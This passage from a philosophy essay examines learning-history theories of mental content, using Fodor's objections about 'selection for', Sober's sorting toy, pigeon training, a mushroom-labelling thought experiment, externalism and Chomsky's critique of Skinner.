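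The fifth step depends on how much the value of a trait varies with circumstances. Green skin can help an animal by hiding it against a green background, but it can also hide the animal from potential mates. Fodor accepts that most sciences have laws that hold only when other things are equal, but he objects that nothing favours the rule "small animals do better, unless something interferes" over the rule "big animals do better, unless something interferes". He concedes that biologists often explain successfully why one kind of creature outlasted another, but he thinks they do it as historians do. For example, Napoleon may have lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for a cavalry charge, and that explanation can be true without any law connecting mud with the outcomes of battles. In Fodor's view, such histories do not support counterfactuals, so they cannot justify the notion of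 selection for a trait.

### "Reinforced for"

Fodor remarks in a footnote to the same paper that "'what is selected for' is a lot like 'what is reinforced'". If food reinforced a pigeon's pecks at red things, and the red things were triangles, then food reinforced pecks at triangles. It does not follow that food reinforced the pigeon *for* pecking at triangles, because only "reinforced for" distinguishes coextensive properties. A theorist who says that the pigeon's state is about red because food reinforced the pigeon for responding to red therefore has to explain what makes it true that the reinforcement was for responding to red rather than to triangles.

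Fodor adds in the footnote that reward depends on behaviour, and that mental states with different contents can produce the same behaviour. A pigeon that pecks because it recognises red and one that pecks because it recognises triangles get the same 54 helpings of food, so the food strengthens whichever state caused the pecking. Fodor compares this with an older dispute about behaviourism. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle identified mental states with dispositions. These depend partly on what a creature would do in situations that never arise, so two pigeons with the same record of pecks can have different dispositions.

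Unlike evolution, laboratory training involves an agent, the experimenter. If she meant to teach the pigeon about red, she was rewarding it for responding to red, just as Granny was selecting for market value. But the naturalistic constraint rules out explaining the pigeon's content by hers. Even without the constraint, her intention settles only what she was trying to teach. If she had meant to teach it about triangles instead, the same pigeon could have had the same experiences and ended up with the same brain. And when an animal learns without a trainer, there are no trainer's intentions to appeal to.

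Laws are a more promising way to support the counterfactuals about the pigeon. "Colour beats shape" is no better as a law than "small beats big", since the winner may depend on the species, the brightness of the display and what the animal learned before. But a law could mention all of these. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober makes the corresponding point about evolution in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). He thinks Fodor's candidate laws fail because they leave out the environment.

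Sober's (2010) counterexample, in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, is Ronald Fisher's model of the ratio of sons to daughters. In a simple version, mating is random, sons and daughters require the same resources to rear, and each parent produces either only sons or only daughters. If males outnumber females, there is selection for producing daughters. This generalization supports counterfactuals about any population that meets its conditions. Sober adds that the gravitational force on the earth depends on the mass of everything else, and nobody takes this to show that there are no laws of gravity.

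A law of learning of this pattern might be that when two features predict food equally well, the more conspicuous one comes to control the animal's behavior. Fodor's point about context does not rule out laws of this form, whether or not this one is true. But under such a law, which feature takes control depends on what is conspicuous to pigeons, and that is not part of the contingency between stimulus and food.

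### Sober's sorting machine

Sober's best-known reply, which does not need laws, uses a toy he described in a 1984 book. The toy contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls, along with discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When a child shakes it, the red balls stay at the top and the green balls fall to the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but for being small and not for being green. It does this without a mind, even though size and colour are coextensive among the balls.

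Fodor discusses a variant in which a filter with round holes lets through round pebbles, all of them red. He agrees that a round green pebble would have gone through, but he thinks this counterfactual is true because of how the filter works, not because of a law of selection. He also objects that the filter is a poor model of evolution, since it would work the same way on a single pebble, whereas Darwinian selection requires competition. In a version of the reply that Sober quotes, Fodor adds that if the filter is typical, there can be no general theory of selection, because selection mechanisms will have little in common.

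Sober thinks this answer concedes the argument. If the structure of a filter can make a counterfactual true, then agents and laws are not the only things that can, and the third step is false. Nature also contains plenty of such mechanisms. Sober's objection seems right. Fodor might still be correct that the mechanisms are too varied for a general theory, but in each case there would be a fact about which trait mattered.

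Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini tried again in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), which presents natural selection and Skinner's theory of learning side by side. According to Sober, they objected that what a sorting device selects for depends on its user's purpose. A cook sieving flour wants the smallest particles, while a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober replies that he had stipulated that the aim was for balls to reach the bottom. With the opposite aim, the toy would select balls for being big, but it would still sort them by size and not by colour.

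The toy illustrates Sober's definition, on which there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully. Every heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but there was selection only for pumping, because pumping keeps animals alive and the noise does not. On this view "selection for" is intensional only because causal explanation is. Saying that a ball fell because it was small is different from saying that it fell because it was green, even if all the small balls are green.

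The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *It Got Eaten* (2010), reaches a similar conclusion by considering a single death. In his example, a gene gives some animals both a conspicuous skin and an unusually coloured internal organ, and a predator sees one of these animals and eats it. We can find out that the skin contributed to its death and the organ's colour did not by looking at how each figured in the animal's life. The same can be true of a thousand animals, and then there has been selection against the conspicuous skin. Godfrey-Smith thinks Fodor gives counterfactuals the wrong role. On Godfrey-Smith's view, we learn what the traits do and the counterfactuals summarise what we have learned, so we don't first survey them to discover which trait mattered.

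Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied to similar critics that they had denied only that natural selection distinguishes between two correlated traits, not that one of them might cause reproductive success. Godfrey-Smith answers that selection for a trait consists only in that trait causing reproductive success, so nothing further is required.

### Two mechanisms in the pigeon's box

These replies are convincing about evolution. They help less with learning, because the pigeon's box contains two mechanisms, the feeder and the pigeon.

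Suppose the feeder is connected to a light sensor behind a red filter. Apart from its occasional faults, it would have delivered food for pecks at a red circle and none for pecks at a green triangle. If we count these dispositions as part of the contingency, food depended on red and not on shape, although a shape detector would have produced the same record of pecks and food. If instead a computer chooses the picture and sets the feeder at the same moment, food depends on the computer's choice, and neither redness nor triangularity plays any part in delivering it. Sober's reasoning gives a definite answer for each of these feeders.

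But the pigeon might respond to shape whichever feeder is in the box, and during training it would get just as much food as a pigeon that responds to colour. So we can know exactly why the food arrived and still not know what the pigeon learned. Evolution is different because once we know which trait helped animals survive, we know what selection was for, and there is no learner whose state we still have to identify.

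If we look inside the pigeon instead, there can also be a fact about which property makes it peck, as the sorting machine shows. Perhaps pecking depends on cells that respond to long-wavelength light and would also respond to that light from a circle. Then the triangle's colour makes the pigeon peck, just as a ball's size makes it fall.

A defender of Dretske can argue that, before training, the pigeon has one internal state that indicates red and another that indicates triangles. Dretske requires indication to be lawful, so the first state does not indicate triangles merely because red things were triangular for a few weeks. If training gives the first state control over pecking, on his account that state has the function of indicating red. This answer is definite, and it depends on the pigeon's history because the state gained control during training.

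Food came equally often with both states, however, so the contingency does not explain why the colour state gained control and the shape state didn't. Perhaps colours are more vivid to pigeons, or this pigeon had earlier found food under something red. "Learning history" can mean everything that happened to the pigeon and inside it during training, or only what brought reward. The red triangle shows that what brought reward is not enough to fix content. This example does not refute an account that also includes how the learner was disposed to learn, but on such an account the objective contingency does not fix content by itself.

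### Testing the pigeon afterwards

After training, the experimenter shows the pigeon red circles and green triangles to find out which property it learned.

| What controls pecking | Red circle | Green triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | pecks | does not peck |
| Triangular | does not peck | pecks |
| Red or triangular | pecks | pecks |
| Red and triangular | does not peck | does not peck |

In *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2009) considers an animal that has learned to choose green triangles. He agrees that its training does not reveal whether it is choosing by colour, by shape or by both, but he doesn't think this is a problem, because scientists routinely separate correlated variables by experiment. A biologist can test whether foxes owe their success to their speed or their smooth tails, and a psychologist can test which features of a stimulus an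 animal responds to, as George Reynolds did with pigeons.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that scientists can do this. As Sober reports, they say that someone who wonders whether the whisky or the ice made her tipsy should try each without the other. They object that natural selection cannot run such an experiment. Sober replies that when scientists intervene, they discover what a mindless process was already doing. A geneticist can disable one of two linked genes to find out which one helps the organism, but that gene was already helping before she intervened. Likewise, the pigeon's pecking depended on colour or on shape before anybody showed it a red circle. The test therefore answers the suspicion that there is no fact about which property the pigeon responds to.

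A test that shows which property a pigeon responds to does not show that the training fixed that property. Suppose two pigeons have identical training records, but in the test one pecks at red circles and the other at green triangles. Their training cannot explain the difference, since it was the same. Even if every pigeon pecked at red circles, that might be because pigeons in general attend to colour. *Darwin was wrong?* makes the related point that Skinner's theory predicts neither result and so can be fitted to both. If the animal responds to red circles, Skinner's followers can say that it was rewarded for responding to red and learned to do so, and if it responds to green triangles, they can say the same about triangles.

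A theory of learning can avoid this if it describes the learner as well as the training. Harnad himself says that we haven't explained behaviour learned through reward until we know how an animal must be built to learn it that way. If we knew in advance that this pigeon finds colour more conspicuous than shape, we could predict that it will peck at red circles. That prediction could fail, so the theory would not be empty. But the pigeon's design would then explain why it learned to peck by colour rather than shape, and the food would explain only why it learned to peck by either.

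Testing also has practical limits. If pecks at red circles bring food during the test, the pigeon may be learning about red for the first time, and if they bring nothing, it may be learning to stop. Experimenters can reduce both effects by showing only a few test items, but each new kind of item only halves the number of classifications that remain open, so three new kinds would reduce the billion to about 134 million. A pigeon that pecks at red circles might still not peck at larger or dimmer ones. An experimenter can test any particular rival classification, but real items can differ in so many ways that she cannot test every rival.

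Even when we know what makes the pigeon peck, we may not know what its state is about. If it pecks at a red circle, it may have learned about red, or it may have learned about red triangles and mistaken the circle for one, as the child mistook a fox for a dog. The predictions in the table hold only if pecks in the test are not errors. We can reasonably assume this for colours and simple shapes in good light, because we have independent evidence that pigeons can tell the shapes apart. The assumption is much less reasonable for the frog. If a frog snaps at a pellet, its state may be about small dark things, or it may be about flies and the frog has mistaken the pellet for one. Testing the frog with flies and pellets separately can therefore still leave the disjunction problem unsolved.

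### Giving up determinate content

One could instead accept that training leaves content open. The philosopher of biology Alex Rosenberg (2013) takes this view of evolution and of the mind. He thinks Fodor's mistake was to suppose that Darwin's theory needs selection for traits at all. In his view, the environment only filters out traits that fall below some local standard. A harmless or slightly harmful trait can get through because its gene lies next to the gene for a useful one. The two traits then spread together until something breaks the chromosome between the genes, and the theory doesn't require selection to have distinguished them before that.

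This picture helps explain training. Unrewarded pecks at green circles discourage any tendency that produces them, while every tendency consistent with the rewards so far remains. Showing the pigeon a red circle and withholding food when it pecks is like breaking the chromosome, because the tendencies to peck at red and to peck at triangles now have different results.

Replacing "selection for" with "selection against" does not remove the original question. In Godfrey-Smith's example the conspicuous skin and the coloured organ always occur together, so we can still ask which of them was selected against. Rosenberg answers this kind of question for the molecule that carries oxygen in our blood, which is also red. He says that the laws of physics and chemistry, together with local conditions, explain why animals would do worse if the molecule carried oxygen badly but not if it were some other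 colour. This is a good answer, but Sober and Godfrey-Smith give much the same one to defend "selection for".

Rosenberg also makes a more radical claim, that thoughts have less determinate content than our sentences suggest. He thinks that only blind variation and filtering could naturalistically explain how thoughts come to be about things, and he grants Fodor that this process cannot single out flies as opposed to flies-or-pellets. His conclusion is quite plausible for frogs, since nothing a frog does seems to require us to choose between the two. It goes too far for the pigeon if it means that responding to red is no different from responding to triangles, because the pigeon's own dispositions can settle which it is doing. A theory of human concepts that accepted this conclusion would also have to accept that perhaps nothing makes the child wrong about the fox, even though her error is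 what the theory was meant to explain.

### Properties that no test can separate

Red and triangular coincided in the box because of the pictures the experimenter chose, and she could have chosen others. Flies and black dots coincide in a particular pond, but someone could separate the two by throwing in black pellets. Other properties coincide because of a law of nature or mathematics, so nobody can produce an item with one but not the other.

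In the pigeon's training, for example, every triangle has three angles and three straight sides. Any closed figure with straight sides that has three of one has three of the other, so if the pigeon learned about shape, we can't use such figures to test whether it learned about three-angled figures or three-sided ones. Colour is another example. In a vacuum, light with a wavelength of 700 nanometres always has a frequency of about 428 trillion cycles per second, because wavelength multiplied by frequency equals the speed of light, so training an animal on one also trains it on the other.

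Counterfactuals are little help with such pairs, because one property cannot occur without the other, or at least not under the laws of nature. Looking at the mechanism helps a little more. Suppose the pigeon pecks at three separate corners with no lines between them, but not at three lines that fail to meet. It evidently uses corners to recognise triangles. But the three corners don't form a closed figure, so the pigeon has made a mistake whether its state is about three-angled figures or three-sided ones. The experiment shows which cue the pigeon relies on, but not which of the two properties its state is about.

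Lawful coincidence is less damaging to learning-history accounts than it may appear. If a concept's content determines when it is applied correctly, then a concept of three-angled figures and a concept of three-sided ones apply correctly to exactly the same closed figures. Applying one could never be correct where applying the other was a mistake, so a theory of error does not have to choose between them. Fodor could treat them as he came to treat WATER and H2O, as different mental symbols with the same content. Followers of Frege, who think the contents differ, do need something more to distinguish them, but so does anyone who explains content by causes or correlations, whether or not learning is involved. The problem is more serious for red and triangular, because a red circle falls under one concept and not the other. A learning-history account has to say which concept the pigeon acquired,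 even if the pigeon never meets a red circle.

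## The argument from the contingencies the learner takes to hold

The pigeon's food came equally often with red and with triangles, so its training did not favour either property. Even when training does favour one property, a learner may be wrong about what brings reward. If what she learns depends on what she believes brings reward, not on what actually does, then she can end up with a concept of something other than the rewarded property, even when the contingency is perfectly clear.

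### The argument in steps

As an argument against learning-history accounts, this worry has two parts. The opening part tries to show that such accounts are false.

1. On a learning-history account, the objective contingencies in training fix the content of the concept that the learner acquires.
2. The content of the concept she acquires depends on the apparent contingency. Learners who take reward to follow different properties acquire concepts of different properties.
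3. Two learners can train under the same objective contingency and take different contingencies to hold, because at least one of them can be mistaken.
4. So learners with the same objective contingency can acquire concepts with different contents, and the learning-history account is false.

The rest of the argument tries to block the obvious repair.

5. A defender could say instead that the apparent contingency fixes content.
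6. Taking a contingency to hold is itself a state with content.
7. So the amended account explains content by appealing to content, which is circular.

If objective contingencies fix content, two learners with the same objective contingencies cannot differ in the content of what they learn. Steps 2 and 3 together imply that they can, so anyone who accepts both has to give up the account in step 1. Someone who holds only that the contingencies help to fix content can accept both steps, but must then say what else helps to fix it.

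This numbered version is a reconstruction. Much of its material comes from the opening chapter of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, where Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini attack Skinner's theory of learning. They do not discuss theories of content there or draw the conclusion in step 4. The charge of circularity follows Fodor's complaint about evolutionary theories of content, where he wrote that he did not suppose "that intentionality can explain itself". The dilemma also resembles the one Fodor found in Noam Chomsky's *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), although there the choice is between a false theory and an empty one.

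### Forty mushrooms

Suppose a teacher shows a trainee 40 mushrooms, one at a time. Twenty are edible and twenty are not, but nobody could tell which by looking. The trainee says "blick" each time, and the teacher praises her if the mushroom is edible and stays silent if it isn't. Eighteen of the edible mushrooms have brown caps, and so do two of the inedible ones. The trainee comes to think that praise follows brown caps.

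The objective contingency between edibility and praise is perfect:

ΔP = P(praise | edible) − P(praise | not edible) = 20/20 − 0/20 = 1

For brown caps it is a little weaker:

ΔP = P(praise | brown) − P(praise | not brown) = 18/20 − 2/20 = 0.8

The trainee's idea is reasonable. The child's parents were paying attention when they praised her for saying "dog", and they also achieved a value of 0.8. Four mushrooms don't fit the trainee's idea, because two brown ones brought silence and two pale ones brought praise. She explains these exceptions by supposing that the teacher wasn't looking.

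The teacher then shuffles the mushrooms and asks her to go through them again, but gives no feedback. She calls the brown-capped ones "blick" and the others "not blick". Whether she makes any mistakes depends on what "blick" means when she says it.

| Mushroom | Number | Her answer | If "blick" means edible | If "blick" means brown-capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, edible | 18 | "blick" | correct | correct |
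| Brown, not edible | 2 | "blick" | error | correct |
| Pale, edible | 2 | "not blick" | error | correct |
| Pale, not edible | 18 | "not blick" | correct | correct |

She gives the same 40 answers whether she means edible or brown-capped. All 40 are right if she means brown-capped, but only 36 are right if she means edible, and one of the four mistakes might poison somebody.

This differs from the case of the red triangles, where every feature under discussion had the same ΔP. Here, four times in training, a mushroom has one of the two properties without the other, and edibility has the stronger contingency with praise. A theorist who thinks content follows the strongest contingency will therefore say the trainee means edible by "blick". A supporter of the argument will find this hard to believe, because edibility played no part in how the trainee sorted the mushrooms, and she would call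 deadly brown ones "blick" without hesitation.

Another 400 mushrooms in the same proportions would leave both values of ΔP unchanged, though the learner might start to wonder about so many exceptions. If the teacher instead chose mushrooms so that half of each kind had brown caps, brown caps would have a ΔP of 0, and the learner would probably give up her idea. A defender of learning-history accounts might conclude that mismatch is only a stage in learning, and that content depends on the contingency she would eventually settle on. But that further training never took place. If it determines what she means now, then her meaning depends on what she would do, not only on what happened to her. Even with that training, she might replace brown caps with another wrong idea, such as a sweet smell.

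### Events as mentally represented

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini give a reason to think that the learner's own view of things matters. On Skinner's theory, they say, only actual reinforcement of actual behaviour can affect learning. An experimenter's plan to change the pattern of reward on Tuesday has no effect on the learner's habits on Monday. Natural selection is limited in the same way, since the fact that a river will dry up next week does not affect the fitness of the animals drinking from it today.

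Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think that a creature with a mind can respond to an event it has no contact with, if it responds to the event "as mentally represented". Their example is someone who is tempted to cheat on her income tax but pays because she thinks the authorities would probably catch her and put her in jail, and her cats would then miss her. She never goes to jail, yet the thought of jail affects what she does. Skinner wanted a psychology without mental causes of this kind, just as Darwin wanted a biology without them. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think Darwin was right, because "evolution really is mindless", but that "Skinner was wrong: learning is not."

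The taxpayer responds to an event that does not happen, whereas the mushroom trainee responds to a contingency that does not hold quite as she supposes. To adapt the tax example, suppose the tax office has quietly stopped checking returns. Cheating is now safe for everyone in the street, but one resident still believes it leads to jail and pays in full. Her neighbour has heard the news and cheats. They live under the same objective contingency but behave differently because they take different contingencies to hold.

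This is good evidence that people act on apparent contingencies, but weaker evidence for step 2, which concerns what a new concept is about. The taxpayer already has concepts of tax, jail and cats, and she uses them to decide what to do. Her false view of the risk changes her conduct but not the content of those concepts. The version of the argument that Fodor gave in a series of lectures has the same gap. As Harnad summarises it, people choose by what they have in mind, and Skinner went wrong by ignoring this. That claim is about choosing with existing concepts rather than acquiring new ones.

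Another passage in the same chapter is more directly about acquisition. On Skinner's theory, learning is the gradual strengthening of habits, so it should never involve what Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call "sudden insights into the character of environmental contingencies". Yet people report such insights. At the 23rd mushroom the trainee might think "It's the brown ones!" and, without any further praise, start sorting differently. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini describe the evidence for such jumps as anecdotal, but psychologists have also trained people and animals who ended up following a rule other than the rewarded one.

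Suppose a second trainee sees the same 40 mushrooms, gets the same praise, and notices a faint smell that all the edible ones share and none of the others have. The two trainees sort four of the mushrooms differently because they have different ideas about what earned praise. This leaves open whether they have different concepts or only different opinions.

### Recruitment and the brown caps

Dretske's accounts fit step 1 to different degrees. In his 1981 account, a pupil's concept is about the property she became sensitive to, whatever her teacher was rewarding, so Dretske could agree that the trainee has acquired a concept of brown caps. Reward has a larger role in his 1988 account, where the rat's indicator of the light comes to control the lever press because food depends on the light.

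The mushroom case fits this reasoning, even though the teacher tied praise to edibility and an indicator of brown caps gained control of the word. The trainee had no indicator of edibility for praise to recruit, but she could see brown caps, and saying "blick" to a brown cap earned praise 18 times out of 20. This too is an objective contingency, even if the teacher never thought about it. On the 1988 account, it can explain why the indicator of brown caps gained control, and her concept is therefore about brown caps. Dretske thus reaches the same verdict as supporters of the argument, without mentioning what she thought praise depended on.

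This defence relies on a strict notion of indication. If a correlation of 18 in 20 is enough for indication, the same state in the trainee's head indicates edibility as well as brown caps, and Dretske again faces the problem of the monarchs and viceroys. On the strict notion, the mushroom example refutes only the simpler view that content follows the teacher's rule or the strongest contingency.

To trouble Dretske, we need a learner whose idea has no support in the record at all. Suppose the teacher lays the mushrooms out in two rows, with ten edible and ten inedible ones in each. The trainee happens to get praise for the first few on the left, and she decides that praise follows mushrooms on the left:

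ΔP = P(praise | left) − P(praise | right) = 10/20 − 10/20 = 0

Most people would soon drop the idea. If she keeps it, her indicator of left and right controls what she says, although praise never depended on the row. The fact that it indicates the left row therefore cannot explain its control in the way Dretske requires, so training has not given it a function. Dretske would have to say that "blick" has acquired no content from the training. He might accept this, because the trainee could already think about left and right, so she has not learned a new concept. But she applies the word quite consistently, and it is odd to say that she means nothing by it. This case therefore supports the argument better than the brown caps do, if we trust the intuition that she means something.

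### A false belief about edible mushrooms

Two people can sort things differently and still share a concept. If two doctors disagree about whether a rash is measles, they are disagreeing about measles. So perhaps the trainee has a concept of edible mushrooms but falsely believes that they are the ones with brown caps. If so, step 2 is false, because a different apparent contingency would have changed her belief without changing her concept.

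Externalist philosophers have given reasons to take this reply seriously. They hold that the content of a person's words and thoughts depends partly on her surroundings. Hilary Putnam pointed out in the 1970s that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still applied only to elms, because other speakers could tell the trees apart and he used the word as they did. In 1979 Tyler Burge extended this point from words to beliefs. He imagined a patient who tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so the patient is wrong. He accepts the doctor's correction and does not claim that he meant something else by the word. Burge concludes that the patient had a false belief about arthritis, even though he did not fully understand what arthritis is.

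The trainee's idea about praise is incomplete, and her understanding of "blick" may be equally incomplete. She might think that the teacher is testing whether she can spot brown caps, or that he is teaching her to recognise some useful kind of mushroom by its brown cap. Either way, she takes praise to follow brown caps, but in the second case she regards the caps as evidence and leaves open what they are evidence of. Learners who take the same contingency to hold can therefore plausibly have different concepts, so the apparent contingency does not settle content by itself.

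What the trainee does with the word may help us decide. Greenberg (2000), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, a dissertation on incomplete understanding, gives the example of Bruno, who takes the train because he believes that safety matters more than price. This explanation credits him with the concept of safety and not, say, comfort. Suppose the trainee adds a mushroom to the soup because she thinks it is a blick. If "blick" means edible, her reason is clear. If it means brown-capped, she must also believe that brown-capped mushrooms are good to eat. She may well believe that, so this one action doesn't prove much. It would be more revealing if she called a mushroom "blick" while knowing it was poisonous.

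The externalist reply works well when "blick" is already a word in the teacher's language and the trainee means to use it as he does. Suppose he tells her that one of her blicks could kill her. She is behaving like Burge's patient if she answers that she was wrong to call it a blick, but not if she answers that she knew it was poisonous but it does have a brown cap. A critic might say that even in the first case she has only now learned what the word means, and that her earlier thoughts were about brown caps. An externalist can reply that she calls her earlier opinion false, whereas the opinion that the mushroom had a brown cap was true. This seems a fair answer, at least for a trainee who wanted to learn the teacher's concept from the start.

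But deference of this kind explains how the trainee can mean edible without supporting the learning-history account. Suppose the teacher means edible by "blick" but, in poor light, judges the mushrooms by their caps. He praises her for all 20 brown mushrooms and for none of the pale ones. ΔP is now 1 for brown caps and 0.8 for edibility, the reverse of the earlier values. If she defers to him, she still means edible, even though brown caps now predict praise better than edibility does.

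Two trainees can also take the same contingency to hold and mean different things by a word. Suppose that in another village "blick" means brown-capped, but a careless teacher happens to make mistakes about four mushrooms, the two inedible brown ones and the two edible pale ones. The trainee there gets praise for the same mushrooms as the original trainee, and she too comes to think that praise follows brown caps. If she defers to her teacher, she means brown-capped, whereas the original trainee means edible. The two trainees differ in how people in their villages use the word, but the objective and apparent contingencies are the same for both.

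A defender could widen the objective contingency to include what the rest of the village would praise and correct. This would distinguish the villages without mentioning anyone's intentions. But villagers make mistakes about mushrooms, and those mistakes would then become part of what the word means, just as the parents' mistakes at dusk could have become part of the concept DOG.

Deference also needs explaining. The reply relies on at least two states with content, the trainee's intention to use "blick" as the teacher does and the teacher's concept of edible things. This is a problem only for a learning-history theorist who borrows Putnam and Burge's reply to complete a naturalistic theory of content. Putnam and Burge did not offer their examples as such a theory, so it is no criticism of them.

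When there is nobody to defer to, the reply can beg the question. Imagine a forager who has no teacher and learns about mushrooms by eating them and seeing whether she gets ill. She comes to avoid pale mushrooms and eat brown ones, including an occasional brown one that makes her ill. Saying that she has a false belief about edible mushrooms assumes that her concept is a concept of edible mushrooms, which is what the account was supposed to show. If the only ground for this assumption is that eating edible mushrooms went well for her, the reply only repeats step 1.

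Putnam's work suggests another way to defend the assumption, without appealing to deference. On his view, "water" applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the liquid speakers first used the word for, even if they know nothing about that nature. If all the mushrooms the forager ate without getting sick had belonged to a single species, her concept might cover that species, including its pale specimens. But edible mushrooms belong to many species and have little in common beyond being safe to eat. Something must also make the mushrooms she ate safely the relevant samples, rather than the brown ones she was attending to. Putnam's approach is therefore more promising for a concept of chanterelles than for a concept of edible things.

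### Amending the account

A defender who finds the mushroom example convincing could give up objective contingencies altogether and say that the trainee's concept is about brown caps because the trainee took praise to follow brown caps. This amended account also gives an answer for the row of mushrooms on the left, where Dretske's account gave none.

But taking praise to follow brown caps is itself a state about brown caps. It is correct if praise does follow brown caps and mistaken if it doesn't, so by appealing to this state, the amended account explicitly assumes the standard of correctness that a theory of content has to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories describes it as a recurring problem that attempts to isolate the causes that matter to content "threaten to smuggle in semantic elements".

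Skinner made a related complaint about psychologists who explain an animal's behaviour by what it expects. In a passage from "Are Theories of Learning Necessary?" reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he wrote that if we say an animal acts as it does because it expects food, explaining learned behaviour becomes "the task of accounting for expectancy". Harnad, who has little sympathy with Skinner's theory, makes a similar point. He says Skinner was wrong to ignore that people often do things because they have made up their minds to, but that citing such a decision is "not an explanation either".

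Skinner's complaint, that one task has been exchanged for another, is milder than a charge of circularity. Such an exchange can be progress, since a psychologist who wants to know why the trainee sorts by colour learns something useful from hearing what the trainee expects. The amended account becomes circular only if it is offered as a theory of content in general, because the trainee's expectation then needs the same kind of explanation as her concept. A defender could avoid the circle by applying the account only to learned concepts and explaining the content of expectations in some other way. But that other theory would then explain how anything comes to be about brown caps in the first place, and learning history would explain only how "blick" came to share that content.

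One could also deny that taking a contingency to hold is a state with content. "Selection for" seemed to require a mind until Sober explained it in causal terms, and perhaps "takes" can be explained the same way. On this proposal, the trainee takes praise to follow brown caps if, as a result of the praise, brown caps now prompt her to say "blick" and other features do not. A pigeon, or something much simpler, could meet this condition. The amended account would then describe only causes, and step 6 would be false.

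A supporter of the argument cannot reject this sense of "takes" as too thin and then rely on it elsewhere. In the thin sense, step 2 is plausible for every animal that learns, because what comes to prompt a response depends on the learner as well as on the reward. Even Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that Skinner's theory failed partly because it underestimated the structure inside the animal. That structure need not involve any thoughts about reward. In the richer sense, in which the taxpayer takes cheating to lead to jail, step 6 is hard to deny, but step 2 then covers only learners who form a view about what brings reward. It is far from obvious that a sea slug forms such a view when an experimenter shocks its tail.

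The thin sense also creates a problem for the defender. If brown caps prompt the trainee's answer, then so might a brown leaf that she glimpses at dusk. She has not taken praise to follow leaves, and we want to say that she mistook the leaf for a mushroom. A defender who counts everything that prompts the answer cannot call this a mistake, and one who counts only some of the prompts faces the disjunction problem again.

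## Chomsky's critique of Skinner and how far the parallel goes

In 1959 Chomsky posed a similar dilemma for Skinner's account of speech, which explained what people say by stimuli and reinforcement. He argued that "stimulus" and "reinforcement" in their laboratory senses apply to very little of what people say, and that stretching them to cover whatever speakers notice, want and believe only restates ordinary descriptions of speakers. Some philosophers have since treated this argument as a reason to reject behavioural theories of concepts too, so it matters how much of it applies to those theories.

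### What *Verbal Behavior* set out to do

*On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Palmer, 2006) traces Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior* (1957) to a conversation in 1934. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead told Skinner that behaviourism could not explain language and challenged him to account for the remark "No black scorpion is falling upon this table", made when there was no scorpion in the room to prompt it. Skinner started an outline that night and worked on the book, with interruptions, for more than twenty years.

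He wanted to find the variables on which an utterance depends and to show how they combine. The variables were the kind that psychologists control in experiments with rats and pigeons:

what a speaker says = f(present stimuli, history of reinforcement, deprivation)

Deprivation here means something like the number of hours since an animal last ate. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky objects to Skinner's confidence that the function relating such inputs to responses is simple and that the speaker's own contribution to it is trivial. He does not object to looking for a function of this kind. Without independent evidence about the nervous system, he says, anyone who studies the causes of behaviour has to work from the record of inputs and responses.

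Skinner classified utterances by what controls them rather than by their grammar. A "tact" is an utterance that an object, event or property evokes, as when a child sees a spaniel and says "dog". A "mand" is one that has regularly brought a particular result, as "Pass the salt" brings salt. *Verbal Behavior* reports almost no experiments. Skinner had some data on how people learn nonsense names but left them out because he could find no experiments for most of his analysis. He described the book as an interpretation of everyday speech that used principles established under simpler conditions, and he thought most of astronomy was interpretation in the same sense.

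### Stimuli that nobody can name in advance

According to Skinner, when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. But she might have said "Tilted", "Hanging too low", "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Chomsky thinks Skinner could only answer that some other property of the painting would then have been the stimulus. Similarly, if she looks at a red chair and says "red", the stimulus is its redness, and if she says "chair", the stimulus is whatever makes it a chair. Because every description gives a property, some property will always fit the remark, and in Chomsky's words, "we identify the stimulus when we hear the response".

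In his earlier work, Skinner had been stricter, counting part of the environment as a stimulus only if experiments showed a smooth, repeatable relation between it and some behaviour. The light in a rat's box meets this standard, because an experimenter can switch it on and count the lever presses. Nobody had shown a comparable relation for "Dutch". On a looser reading, the stimulus is whatever the viewer noticed about the painting, so saying that Dutchness controlled her response means little more than that she said "Dutch" because she noticed that the painting was Dutch.

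Proper names are a further difficulty for Skinner's view that the thing named controls the name, because people mostly use them when the person or place is elsewhere. Chomsky replied that he had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" although neither had ever stimulated him, and concluded that "control" was a misleading substitute for "refer". This part of the review bears at least indirectly on content, because Skinner claimed that his analysis of tacts improved on the traditional notions of reference and meaning.

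Chomsky supposes, for the sake of example, that all and only vertebrates have hearts. "Vertebrate" and "creature with a heart" then apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. Skinner can say that different properties control the two responses, but he must then explain why the same property controls "vertebrate" and "creature with a spine" while a different one controls "creature with a heart". Chomsky thinks the only available answer is that "vertebrate" and "creature with a spine" are synonymous. If so, we need meaning to tell the properties apart and cannot also use the properties to explain meaning.

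Skinner noticed that training examples have properties besides the one the community rewards, and he used this to explain metaphors. Someone may call Juliet the sun because she shares with it some property that was present when the speaker learned the word "sun", even though praise never depended on that property. Chomsky answered that any two things have indefinitely many properties in common, so this kind of explanation is available for any comparison a speaker makes.

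### Reinforcers that never arrive

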